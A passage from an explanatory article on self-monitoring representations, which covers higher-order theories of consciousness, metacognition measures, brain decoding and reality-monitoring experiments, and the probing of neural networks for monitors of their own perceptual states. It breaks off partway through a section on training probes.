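# Self-Monitoring Representations in Neural Networks and How They Are Tested for Mismatch

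## What is a representation that monitors a perceptual state?

A self-monitoring representation is a state in a system that carries information about another of the system's states. Most of what a brain or an artificial neural network represents is in the outside world, such as a face, a word or the edge of a table. Some of its representations may instead concern its own processing, such as how reliable its current representation of a face is. Psychologists and philosophers have studied such states in people for decades, mostly in research on consciousness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and researchers now look for them in artificial networks too.

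Suppose an image classifier, a network that names what a photograph shows, receives a blurred photograph of a cat. Halfway through the network, a pattern of activity appears that the network produces for cats and little else, so the pattern encodes "cat". The pattern is fainter than usual. If a later part of the network then enters a state that depends on this faintness and encodes "the cat signal is weak", that state represents the network's own activity rather than anything in the photograph. It is hard to tell whether a real network has such a state, because a state that encodes "this picture is blurred" would behave in nearly the same way.

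### Layers, activations and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and produces a new list for the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, so a late layer could in principle take the strength of an early signal as its input. But the early signal is also still present in the late layer's activations, alongside anything that might be monitoring it, which makes it harder for experimenters to tell the two apart.

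Experimenters use probes to find out what a network's activations encode, because nobody can tell by looking at a list of several thousand numbers. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input with the property they care about, and train a small classifier (often only a weighted sum with a threshold) to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the information is in the activations, though showing that the network uses it takes further experiments.

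### First-order and monitoring representations

*How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) distinguishes representations by what they are about. A first-order representation is about the environment or the agent's dealings with it, including objects and their features, memories, goals and possible actions. A higher-order representation is about a first-order representation. On their account, a structure that covaries statistically with something is a representation only if the observer uses it to perceive, reason or act. For neural networks, "monitoring representation" is a safer name for a higher-order representation because it doesn't suggest a position in the stack of layers.

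A higher layer is a layer later in the computation, and its representations need not be about the network's own states. The last layers of an image classifier may encode "vet's waiting room", which is more abstract than "cat" but still only about the photograph. Peters and Azimi Asrari similarly warn that, in brains, representations involved in "higher order cognition", such as task switching, are higher-order in this sense only if they are about the agent's own states.

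Research on the brain often uses a representation's location as a proxy for its content. In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown take first-order representations to be activity in early sensory areas and higher-order ones to be activity in the prefrontal cortex, perhaps with parietal areas. At one point they count a mechanism as higher-order partly because it probably resides in the prefrontal cortex. This is a reasonable working convention, and even their main opponent, the philosopher Ned Block, finds it plausible. But layer 30 of a transformer has no established function that would justify the same shortcut.

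### What a monitor can encode

A monitor of the cat pattern can encode the pattern's strength, meaning how far it rises above its resting level. It can also encode noise, meaning how much the pattern would vary if the same photograph were shown again. Two equally strong signals can differ a lot in noise. The monitor can encode source as well, since a cat pattern can come from a photograph or from the system's own activity. Finally, it may encode the pattern's content again, including "cat". How a brain estimates its own noise is the subject of a separate literature, much of it Bayesian.

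Three higher-order theories of consciousness use different items from this list. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. Their descriptions of the monitor are useful for studying neural networks whether or not their claims about consciousness are true.

The sparest monitor belongs to Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*. It has a single dimension, running from "absent" to "present", and holds nothing about what is present. Fleming writes *W* for the possible perceptual contents (left-tilted grating, right-tilted grating, nothing), *x* for the sensory sample and *A* for the awareness state. The system computes

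P(A | x) ∝ P(A) Σ_W P(W | A) P(x | W),

which means that it sums over all the contents that could have produced the sample and keeps only the verdict on presence. One of his simulations puts the average sample at (1.5, 0.5) for a left tilt, (0.5, 1.5) for a right tilt and (0.5, 0.5) for nothing, with unit variance. With equal prior odds, a sample at (2, 2) then gives a probability of 0.73 that something is there, while its tilt is a coin toss. A sample at (1.5, −0.5) gives only 0.48 for presence, yet if anything is there, left beats right by about seven to one. Presence and content come apart in both directions.

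The verdict "present" describes the screen, but it also depends on beliefs about the visual system, so *A* is more than an ordinary first-order estimate. Fleming's thought experiment illustrates this. A person sits in a dark room, once with eyes open and once with eyes closed, and a tone warns of a possible faint flash. Activity in the early visual areas is identical both times, but with eyes closed the person can be sure of not having seen anything. The difference comes from the person's beliefs about how good the visual channel currently is. Fleming therefore allows for a second dimension, which encodes whether anything could be seen at all.

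In Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, the monitor also tracks the source of a perceptual signal. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, motivates this by pointing out that neurons fire for many reasons. Face-selective neurons can fire spontaneously at rates as high as those a real face evokes, experimenters can decode remembered objects from visual areas after the objects have gone, and an expected stimulus can activate its representation before it arrives. A system that treated all these signals as reflecting the present world would make errors. The theory therefore posits a discriminator, which weighs cues such as the signal-to-noise ratio, whether the signal changes with one's intentions, and how predictable it is. Its output combines a judgment of the signal's reliability with a pointer, a symbol that refers to where information is stored without copying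 it. In Michel's example, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now", where 101 is the address of a signal for a red dot.

In *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Brown defends the richest monitor, a higher-order representation that represents a lower-level one and repeats its content, possibly in another format. Peters and Azimi Asrari count one dimension for Fleming's monitor (strength), two for Lau's (strength and source) and more for Brown's (strength, source and content). This count slightly simplifies Fleming's paper, which allows an optional second dimension, but it implies that a probe for "cat or lorry" should fail on a monitor of Fleming's kind and succeed on one of Brown's. The result for Lau's monitor is harder to predict because, if cats and lorries have different addresses, a probe could recover the content from the pointer alone, even though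 the monitor copies none of it.

### Telling a monitor from another feature of the input

A representation monitors a perceptual state if it varies with that state while the input stays fixed, can misrepresent that state, and is used in later processing. Together, these conditions distinguish a monitor from a representation of another feature of the input.

When a brain is shown the same image repeatedly, neural noise makes its internal state vary. Most artificial networks produce identical activations every time they process the same photograph, so the experimenter has to create the variation, for example by directly weakening the activation pattern that represents the cat.

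A thermometer outside a window doesn't monitor a perceptual state. Its reading can be wrong, but only about the air, and the thermometer contains no other representation for the reading to vary with. A temperature sensor on a computer chip comes closer, because it measures the system that contains it, can be wrong, and supplies a reading that the fan controller uses. But the chip's heat doesn't represent anything, so the sensor is self-directed but isn't a monitor in the relevant sense.

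The softmax score of a classifier is a more serious candidate, since people routinely treat it as the network's confidence. Softmax is the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and lorry become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If someone dampens the cat pattern while the photograph stays the same, the cat probability will normally fall, so the score varies with the state. But it is a poor measure of the state's strength because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 1 and 0 give the same 0.73 as scores of 11 and 10. Softmax also can't be wrong about the raw scores, because it is a fixed formula applied to them, although it can be wrong about the photograph. An image classifier has no later processing that could use the softmax score. A language model samples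 a token from the probabilities and takes that token as its next input, but doesn't pass on the token's probability. The network could still have a monitor elsewhere that correlates with the softmax score.

Edge detection shows why no single condition is enough. A first-layer unit that responds to vertical boundaries has only pixels beneath it, so it has no representation to monitor. A fourth-layer unit that responds to long contours takes edge units as its input, varies with them when the photograph is fixed, and feeds later processing. If the last two properties were sufficient, nearly every feature in a deep network would count as a monitor of the features below it.

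The contour unit is excluded because its errors are about the image rather than about the edge units. Suppose an experimenter switches on a row of edge units although the photograph shows a blank wall. If the contour unit responds, it is wrong, since there is no contour, but a monitor of edge activity that responds is correct. The two units may behave identically in this experiment, so whether the response is an error depends on how the rest of the network uses it. The unit is a first-order feature if later layers use its activity as evidence of a contour, and a monitor if they use it to set how much weight to give the edge units. The requirement that a monitor can err about its target therefore depends on the requirement of use, and a probe alone can't establish that either is met.

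### Four kinds of mismatch

Once there is a monitor and a state for it to monitor, the two can disagree in four ways.

The monitor may have the wrong content. In a standard philosophical example, a person's first-order state represents red while a higher-order state represents the person as seeing blue. A network's equivalent would be a cat pattern in the middle layer and a later state that encodes "strong dog signal". The monitor may also misrepresent a signal's strength, and Lau and Brown describe a laboratory case. Dobromir Rahnev, Brian Maniscalco and colleagues showed people gratings at attended and unattended locations, using higher contrast at the unattended ones to equalise d′, the distance between the "grating" and "no grating" signals in units of their spread. People still reported seeing a grating more often at the unattended location, whether or not one was there.

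The proposed explanation is that inattention makes the signal more variable while people use the same criterion for "seen" at both locations. For example, suppose the attended signal averages 0 without a grating and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1, and the unattended signal averages 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2. In both cases d′ is 1. With a shared criterion of 1.5, people would report a grating at the attended location on 31% of trials with one and 7% of trials without, compared with 60% and 23% at the unattended location. A sceptic can call this response bias rather than misrepresentation. Lau and Brown answer that visibility ratings also rose and that the effect survived trial-by-trial feedback. This makes a deliberate strategy unlikely, but it does little to rule out an automatic bias in reporting.

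A monitor may also be present when the perceptual state it represents is absent. Lau and Brown's proposed example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects and geometric patterns. If first-order vision depends on that area, these patients have the monitor without the first-order state. But other visual areas survived in every case Lau and Brown cite, and those areas could hold the content of the hallucinations.

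In the reverse case, a perceptual state occurs without a monitor. Michel imagines a person looking at a red dot whose visual activity signals the dot as usual but, because of some malfunction, never activates the discriminator. The person represents the dot but is unaware of seeing it and is not inclined to believe it is there. The usual clinical comparison is blindsight, in which patients respond to things they deny seeing.

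A monitor can represent a signal's content and strength correctly but get its source wrong. It can tag a signal that the system generated itself as coming from outside, which on Lau's theory results in a hallucination, or tag a real signal as imagined. The Charles Bonnet patients may be an example of a wrong source if their surviving visual areas produce the faces they see. If those areas produce no such signal, the same symptoms count as an empty monitor. An experimenter who looks only at the later layer of a network will also be unable to tell these two errors apart.

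### The dispute over monitors without a target

The empty monitor has caused the most trouble in philosophy. The argument starts from the transitivity principle, which in Rocco Gennaro's version, quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Consciousness Paradox*, defines a conscious state as one "whose subject is, in some way, aware of being in it". Block aims at ambitious higher-order theories, which use the principle to explain experience itself; modest ones explain only a different kind of consciousness and escape. As Lau and Brown present it, his objection runs roughly as follows:

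1. A first-order state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it.
2. A higher-order state can represent its subject as being in a first-order state that doesn't exist.
3. For the subject, this is just like the ordinary case in which the first-order state does exist.
4. So there is a conscious experience in the empty case.
5. A state that doesn't exist can't be conscious.
6. So the conscious state must be the higher-order one, and the transitivity principle is wrong.

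David Rosenthal, the philosopher most closely associated with higher-order thought theory, holds that a state can be conscious even if it doesn't exist. If I believe you wrote a letter complaining about the new policy, the letter I have in mind is about the policy even if you never wrote it. Similarly, calling the missing state conscious only means that the higher-order state describes the subject as being in it. Lau and Brown report that some readers find this sensible and others can't accept it. It does seem to change the meaning of "conscious" from a property of a state to a way the subject is described.

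Weisberg (2011) criticizes the notion of experience used in the objection. He distinguishes a moderate reading of "phenomenal consciousness", on which it just means experience, from Block's zealous reading, on which it is something distinct from any cognitive, intentional or functional property. Weisberg holds that higher-order theories account for the moderate sense, that this sense is the one that matters, and that the incoherence appears only if one adopts the zealous sense. This reply will not persuade a reader who already shares Block's notion, but it traces the disagreement to what "phenomenal consciousness" means.

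Brown partly agrees with Block. He holds that having an experience consists in having the higher-order state, and that the transitivity principle never required a relation between two existing states. The empty case, in which a higher-order state occurs without the first-order state it represents, is therefore not a puzzle for him. But his view also implies that first-order states are never phenomenally conscious, even in ordinary vision.

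Lau and Brown also describe a view called joint determination, on which the empty case is not just like the ordinary one. The higher-order state contributes the vividness and refers to a first-order state for the detail. Without the first-order state, the subject would have a sense of seeing colour but would see no particular colour, which Lau and Brown suspect is how peripheral vision often works. Since the higher-order state doesn't duplicate the content, it can't represent blue where the first-order state represents red. But Charles Bonnet patients name what they see quite precisely, so the view requires that some first-order activity survives in them. Lau and Brown don't argue strongly for joint determination and leave the choice to future evidence. Fleming regards his own theory as a variant of this view.

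The two views predict different probe results when the target is missing. Suppose an experimenter deletes the cat pattern from a network and forces the candidate monitor on. If the monitor is of Brown's kind, a probe on it should still distinguish "seeing a cat" from "seeing a lorry". If joint determination is right, the probe should detect "seeing something, vividly" but do no better than chance at telling cat from lorry. In a transformer, the experimenter would also have to delete the copies of the cat pattern further along the residual stream, because the probe might otherwise pick them up. The result would show what format the monitor has, but not whether the network is conscious.

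A probe trained to separate blurred photographs from sharp ones will find a representation of blur. To find a monitor instead, the experimenter needs to use equally blurred photographs and label each one by the measured strength of the cat pattern.

### Type-1 and Type-2 performance

Experimenters often have no access to a candidate monitor and must work from confidence reports. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate two kinds of performance. Type-1 performance is how well a system distinguishes states of the world, such as cats from dogs. Type-2 performance is how well its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones.

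The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is the Type-2 AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half, so a score of 0.5 is chance. Suppose a network classifies six photographs, four correctly with confidence of 90, 80, 70 and 60, and two wrongly with confidence of 75 and 50. That makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. All four correct answers have confidence above 50, and two have confidence above 75, so the Type-2 AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

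Fleming and Lau calculate the same number by varying a confidence threshold. At each threshold, they plot the share of correct answers with confidence at or above it against the share of wrong answers with confidence at or above it, then take the area under the curve. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* applies this method to the confidence judgments of language models.

The measure does not depend on the overall level of confidence. Subtracting 40 from all six ratings would leave the score at 0.75. Fleming and Lau call the ability to separate right from wrong answers metacognitive sensitivity, and the general level of confidence metacognitive bias. Sensitivity does depend on Type-1 performance, however. A system that guesses between two options is right half the time by luck, and no internal signal could distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones. A higher Type-2 AUROC may therefore mean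 only that the task was easier.

A good score also doesn't show that the confidence comes from a monitor. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 proposal that people often explain their own behaviour from general theories about its plausible causes, and are sometimes right without having observed anything in themselves. A network could similarly base its confidence on how blurred an image is. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 of 100 sharp photographs and 60 of 100 blurred ones. If its confidence is high for every sharp photograph and low for every blurred one, its Type-2 AUROC is about 0.75, even though its confidence depends only on the image. Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that differences in confidence reflect noise inside the observer. If all the photographs were equally blurred, this network's confidence wouldn't vary,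 and it would score 0.5.

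## What have read-out experiments on brains shown?

Neuroscientists record brain activity while people perceive, judge and imagine, and look for the signals that confidence and similar judgments depend on. Much of this work uses decoders, the neuroscience term for probes. A decoder receives every measurement from a region at once and can use any difference that improves its predictions, so it may recover information that the brain itself never uses.

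Most of the human experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It records a value for each voxel, a cube of tissue typically two or three millimetres wide that contains a great many neurons.

### From decodable to usable information

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) ran one of the earliest tests of whether the brain uses the information that a decoder can extract from its activity. People in a scanner categorised shapes, and the researchers compared brain activity on correct and incorrect trials. They reasoned that if behaviour depends on a pattern of activity, the pattern should carry more category information when the answer is right. They examined retinotopic cortex, the visual areas whose layout maps the visual field, and lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects.

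*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) reports that category information could be decoded from both lateral occipital cortex and retinotopic cortex. Lateral occipital cortex carried this information only on correct trials, while the patterns in retinotopic cortex were no stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. This suggests that only the lateral occipital information drives behaviour.

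The researchers sorted trials by outcome and did not manipulate brain activity, so the link to behaviour is a correlation. A lapse of attention could weaken the lateral occipital pattern and also cause the error, without the pattern contributing to the answer. Early visual activity could still matter despite the retinotopic result, since most visual signals pass through early areas on their way to lateral occipital cortex. A more modest reading is that, on error trials, the category information was still present in the early areas but did not reach lateral occipital cortex.

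Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, replaced the comparison of right and wrong answers with a prediction about each image. A linear decoder treats the activity in a group of voxels as a point *x* and separates two categories with a flat boundary, *w*·*x* + *b* = 0. The distance of a point from that boundary is

|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖.

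With two voxels, *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −10, the pattern (4, 2) lies 2 units from the decoder's boundary and the pattern (2, 2) lies 0.8 units from it. In standard models of decision-making, evidence far from the boundary is less ambiguous and leads to faster choices. If the brain applies a boundary like the decoder's, people should categorise an image that evokes (4, 2) faster than one that evokes (2, 2). Across many images, distance and reaction time should correlate negatively.

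The researchers tested this on two existing fMRI datasets with 15 participants each. One used 92 objects on a white background and the other 118 objects in natural scenes. The participants did an unrelated task in the scanner, so the reaction times came from other people, 50 for each pair of categories, who sorted the same images online. At every voxel, the researchers trained a decoder on the cluster of voxels around it, measured its accuracy, and correlated each image's distance from the decoder's boundary with the typical reaction time for that image. They calculated the correlation separately for each side of the boundary.

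| Categories | Voxels with above-chance decoding | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (92 objects) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (118 objects) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

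A decoder could tell faces from bodies at more than 10,000 voxels, but its distances predicted behaviour at about 2% as many. For animacy, the share of voxels that predicted reaction times grew from early to late areas along the ventral stream, the visual pathway most closely tied to recognising objects. In the study with whole-brain coverage, prefrontal cortex contained decodable animacy information but showed no sign of the link with reaction times. The researchers expect that the link might appear there if participants were actively categorising in the scanner.

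It is harder to explain why the correlation appears for only one category. Perhaps people look for evidence of an animal and answer "inanimate" only when they find none, so a chair's distance from the boundary doesn't affect how fast they answer. The face-or-body task tested this idea, because neither category is defined as the absence of the other, and the correlation still appeared for only one of them. People may have treated that task as "face or not face", but this is an explanation after the fact. Either way, a decoder can separate two categories even if the brain doesn't use that two-way division.

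Grootswagers and colleagues claim only that the information is in a format suitable for read-out, and stress that the method is correlational. They manipulated brain activity only indirectly, by changing the images, so typical, large or colourful objects may produce both larger distances and faster responses. Because the reaction times came from people outside the scanner, the correlation compares images and can't track one person's internal state from trial to trial. A missing correlation doesn't prove that the brain ignores the information, since the brain may use it in another task or combine it over a wider area than the decoder covered.

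### The argument against the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues give the name "decoder's dictum" to the principle that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They first reconstruct the case for the dictum:

1. Successful decoding shows that information about the experimental conditions is present in the activity.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it.
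3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to a function in the system.
4. A linear decoder resembles what a neuron does when it adds up its inputs, so what the decoder can extract, the brain can probably extract too.
5. So successful linear decoding is good evidence of representation.

They dispute the fourth step. A linear decoder is "informationally greedy", meaning that it will exploit almost any difference between the conditions, though it may well resemble a neuron in form. Their main example is primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons encode the orientation of edges in columns too fine for ordinary voxels to resolve. Decoders recover orientation from V1 anyway, and researchers disagree about why. Voxels may sample the columns unevenly, the map of the visual field may contain a bias, or the edges of the stimulus may leave a trace. On any of these accounts,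 the decoder relies at least partly on how the data are structured, even though V1 does represent orientation.

Higher decoding accuracy doesn't reliably indicate that a brain area encodes more information about a feature. Most neurons in the motion area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But in a study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoders reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. A failure to decode information doesn't show that it is absent, either. In the face-processing areas of macaque monkeys, recordings from single neurons show a strong code for facial identity in the most anterior patches, but fMRI decoding failed to detect it there.

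A link to behaviour is better evidence, but they consider it insufficient too. For instance, V1 activity can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, even though V1 may not represent the illusion's content. Information in an early area may correlate with a choice because a later area converts it into the form the choice depends on.

Ritchie and colleagues propose requiring a psychological model that connects the structure of brain activity to the structure of behaviour. For example, a researcher can ask people how similar various objects look to them, then check whether objects judged similar also evoke similar patterns of activity. The distance method of Grootswagers and colleagues also meets this requirement, since it derives its prediction from a model of decisions. Ritchie and colleagues find it implausible that the information in such studies is present but badly formatted,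 because the format predicts the behaviour. They don't claim that the existing studies settle what any region represents.

Even this may be a little optimistic. Grootswagers and colleagues found the correlation with reaction time in the mid-level visual area V4, and they suggest that decision areas may read V4 directly or that V4 may pass the structure of its activity on to later areas that guide behavior. Distances in V4 would predict reaction times in both cases. The correlation makes it less likely that a decoder has found an accident of measurement, but finding out which region's activity the brain uses would require changing that activity.

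### Performance without awareness

These decoders all target information about the world, but the same difficulty arises for signals about the brain's own states. Blindsight was an early reason to think that such signals can separate from ordinary visual information. Damage to V1 leaves people blind in part of the visual field. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues found that one such patient could point to targets in his blind field with some accuracy when they made him guess, even though he insisted that he saw nothing.

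Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had the blindsight patient GY bet money on his answers. He was right about 70% of the time in his blind field but often bet low when he was right. Visual information guided his answers but mostly didn't guide his bets. Betting didn't require him to describe an experience, so the result makes it less likely that he was simply reluctant to use the word "see".

In blindsight, the manipulation is an injury whose location researchers can't choose, and very few patients have taken part in the detailed experiments. The philosopher Ian Phillips has also recently defended a long-running objection that the patients have weak conscious vision and a strict criterion for reporting it. Forced guessing bypasses that criterion, whereas yes-or-no reports depend on it, and cautious betting could reflect a similar strictness. Blindsight shows that patients can respond accurately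 to stimuli they report not seeing, but researchers still dispute whether the patients lack a monitor or have one with a high threshold.

### Confidence signals in parietal and frontal cortex

Kiani and Shadlen (2009) looked for confidence in single neurons. They trained monkeys to judge which way a field of dots was moving and to answer by looking at one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared before the answer and offered a smaller but certain reward. A monkey that doubted its judgment could choose this safe option.

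The monkeys chose the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief, which they could have done from the difficulty of the stimulus alone, like the network in the blurred-photograph example. But at the same strength and duration of motion, they were more accurate when they had turned down the safe option than when it wasn't offered. They were evidently turning it down on trials where their evidence happened to be better, and they couldn't have picked out those trials from the strength and duration of the motion alone.

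Kiani and Shadlen recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. The neurons fired strongly when the animal was about to choose the target they favoured, weakly when it was about to choose the opposite target, and at an intermediate rate before safe choices. Kiani and Shadlen manipulated the motion and the offer of the safe option but only measured firing rates and choices, so the link between firing and confidence is correlational.

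Whether these neurons monitor anything is also debatable. Intermediate firing may just reflect weak evidence about the dots, which would make it a first-order state. The monitor would then be whatever process converts an intermediate firing rate into a choice of the safe target, and the recordings don't isolate that process.

Cortese and colleagues (2016) used decoded neurofeedback to try to change the confidence signal in people. They first trained a decoder to tell high from low confidence using activity in frontal and parietal areas. Participants then lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, without knowing what controlled it. The disc's size depended on how closely their current brain activity matched the decoder's high-confidence pattern or, in other sessions, its low-confidence pattern. When they judged moving dots again afterwards, their confidence had shifted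 in the direction of the training, but their accuracy had not changed.

This is stronger evidence than a recording, because the experimenters chose which pattern to reward. Their analyses also count against the explanation that participants simply changed how they used the rating scale. But neurofeedback rewards whatever a person does to produce the pattern, including activity elsewhere in the brain, so the results show that the training changed confidence without showing that the decoded pattern was the cause. A greedy decoder may also have picked up something that only accompanies confidence.

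Accuracy can stay the same while the perceptual signal changes, because the signal and its noise can grow together, as in the attention experiments that Lau and Brown discuss. If that happened here, the participants' higher confidence tracked a real change in the strength of the signal. Otherwise, the training made a monitor misrepresent its target, which is the more interesting possibility and probably the more natural reading.

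### Testing for a reality threshold

Confidence concerns the quality of a signal, but a brain that can imagine must also track where the signal came from. Imagining an object activates many of the areas that respond to seeing it. In *Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022), people tried to detect faint striped patterns, called gratings, while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing. Imagining the same grating acted like extra sensory evidence that it was there.

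Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) asked what people make of such a mixture when they have no reason to expect a real stimulus. Online participants imagined a tilted grating while watching flickering noise, and rated how vivid the imagined grating was. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or perpendicular to it. The researchers then asked whether there had been a grating on the screen. They asked each person only once, because anyone who knows that real gratings may appear will start looking for them.

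The researchers compared three models. Let *X* be the strength of the signal from the screen, *V* the strength of the imagery, *P* the strength the person uses to judge whether something is real, and *T* the threshold above which they judge that it is.

If source separation is correct, imagery and perception don't mix, so *P* depends only on what is on the screen. Whether the tilts match shouldn't matter, and reality judgments shouldn't be related to vividness.

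The second model comes from Mary Cheves West Perky, who in 1910 projected faint images onto a spot where people were imagining the same objects and found that nobody noticed the projections. In this model, when a sensory signal matches an intention, the brain attributes the signal to imagination. The simplest form is *P* = α*X* − *V*, where α scales the outside signal. If the model is right, people should be less likely to judge the grating real when they are imagining a matching one, and those who do judge it real should report weaker imagery.

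Source mixing adds the two signals, so *P* = *V* + α*X*, and the same total determines how vivid the imagery seems. Suppose α is 1 and the threshold *T* is 2.5. Imagery of strength 2 and a grating of strength 1 are each below the threshold, but together they reach 3, and the person judges the grating to be real. If the tilts differ, the signals lie on separate dimensions and don't add up. Matching imagery should therefore make people more likely to judge a grating to be real, and their imagery should seem more vivid when they do.

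The results from 272 people fitted source mixing. When the tilts matched, 41% judged the grating real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. Among people with matching tilts, average vividness on a five-point scale was 3.12 for those who judged the grating real and 2.16 for those who judged it imagined. Some participants might have rated the real grating by mistake when asked about their imagery. A second experiment with 339 people therefore included no real grating, and those who wrongly reported one still gave higher vividness ratings than those who didn't (2.8 against 2.29).

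The experimenters controlled whether the tilts matched, so the difference between 41% and 25% is good evidence that matching tilts affected judgment. The link between vividness and judgment is correlational, though it runs in the direction that source mixing predicts and the Perky model rules out.

The threshold may not be fixed. After practising with real gratings, 55% of the people in the first experiment changed their answer about the critical trial, mostly from "imagined" to "real". The pattern across conditions held, but the threshold seems to depend on what people think is likely. When the tilts matched, people who wrongly dismissed the real grating had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone had the same threshold, they should have reported less vivid imagery, because strong imagery would push the total over the threshold. People with vivid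 imagery may set a higher threshold, but the difference was only just significant, so this is weak evidence.

Confidence offers little protection against these errors, because a person can be wrong about the source of a signal without becoming less confident. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming found in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that when imagery made people more willing to report a grating, their criteria for high confidence shifted too. This is what one would expect if both judgments draw on the same total.

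### Vividness or a dedicated reality signal

Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed fMRI data from 35 people who had rated how visible briefly shown pictures were and how vivid imagined ones were. Both ratings correlated with activity in the same frontal areas and in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the frontal lobe. A decoder trained on the strength of one kind of experience also predicted the strength of the other, but with only 52% or 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This hints at a code for strength that is independent of both content and source. But both ratings may also vary with attention or effort, and the researchers suggest that the areas might track attention.

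*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025) used fMRI to record brain activity while 26 people judged whether what they saw was real. Their judgments tracked the combined strength of activity from imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus, a mid-level visual region on the underside of the brain. Trial-to-trial fluctuations in this activity predicted when people would confuse imagery with perception. The activity also interacted with a frontal network that encoded the final yes-or-no judgment. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes the anterior insula as the proposed evaluator, and in Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, Dijkstra interpreted the finding in terms of a threshold.

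Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe higher regions as monitoring the fusiform signals. The results fit this description, but an interaction between two regions doesn't establish which one reads the other. The fusiform fluctuations were also spontaneous, so something else that varied between trials, such as alertness, could have affected both the activity and the judgment.

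If the brain uses strength alone, it needs no separate label for source. Fleming's theory can work this way, but Lau's requires such a label. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, examine the options by asking what imagination is for. Someone imagining whether a sofa will fit through a door needs to know how objects look when they turn. A separate imagination system would wastefully duplicate everything that perception has learned. A copy of the current image alone wouldn't help, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. So the brain reuses its perceptual system for imagination, which creates the problem of telling imagination from perception.

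Dijkstra and colleagues argue that no single cue distinguishes imagination from perception in every case. Imagination often leaves out sensory detail, but some tasks require it, such as working out which foods resemble one that made a person ill. Deliberate control is another possible cue, but images also come to mind unbidden, and people deliberately direct attention when they perceive. They therefore propose a flexible evaluation that weighs several cues, possibly in prefrontal cortex. Their argument about what would work comes with no new data, but it weakens the idea that strength alone could be enough, even though two of them developed the threshold account.

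A collaboration between researchers with rival theories is now preparing a direct test. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) analyzed two public fMRI datasets in which people saw and imagined objects. They used domain adaptation, a machine-learning technique that aligns the statistical distribution of one dataset with that of another. In some regions, the alignment made activity during seeing and imagining more similar but didn't make the objects any easier to decode. Activity in these regions therefore differs between seeing and imagining in a way that doesn't seem to depend on the object. The candidate regions are in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, dorsal parietal cortex and left ventral occipital cortex.

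Such a difference need not be a reality signal. Seeing is usually more vivid than imagining, takes less effort, and involves light reaching the eye, so a region that tracked any of these would also respond differently to the two. Ekhlasi and colleagues present the regions as places to look for a reality signal. To separate such a signal from vividness, an experimenter would have to compare seen and imagined objects that people find equally vivid. A region that encodes only vividness should respond alike to both, while a dedicated reality signal should still differ between them.

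## When does decoding a signal show that the network uses it?

Neuroscientists can rarely change the activity they decode. In an artificial network, experimenters can record every activation, overwrite any of them and rerun the rest of the computation, so they can test directly whether the network uses the signal a probe decodes. Many studies still only use a probe, and in some that also change activations, the intervention doesn't do what the experimenter intended.

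### Training a probe

An experimenter first chooses a layer and a token position. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) studied vision-language models, which take both images and text, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed the question but hasn't written any of its answer, so a probe can't pick up the answer from text the model has already written. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the activations over all input tokens instead. Averaging helps when nobody knows where the information is, but it doesn't show which tokens carried it.

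Each input then supplies one activation vector *h* and a label *y*, such as 1 for photographs of cats and 0 for the rest. The usual probe is logistic regression, which turns each vector into a probability:

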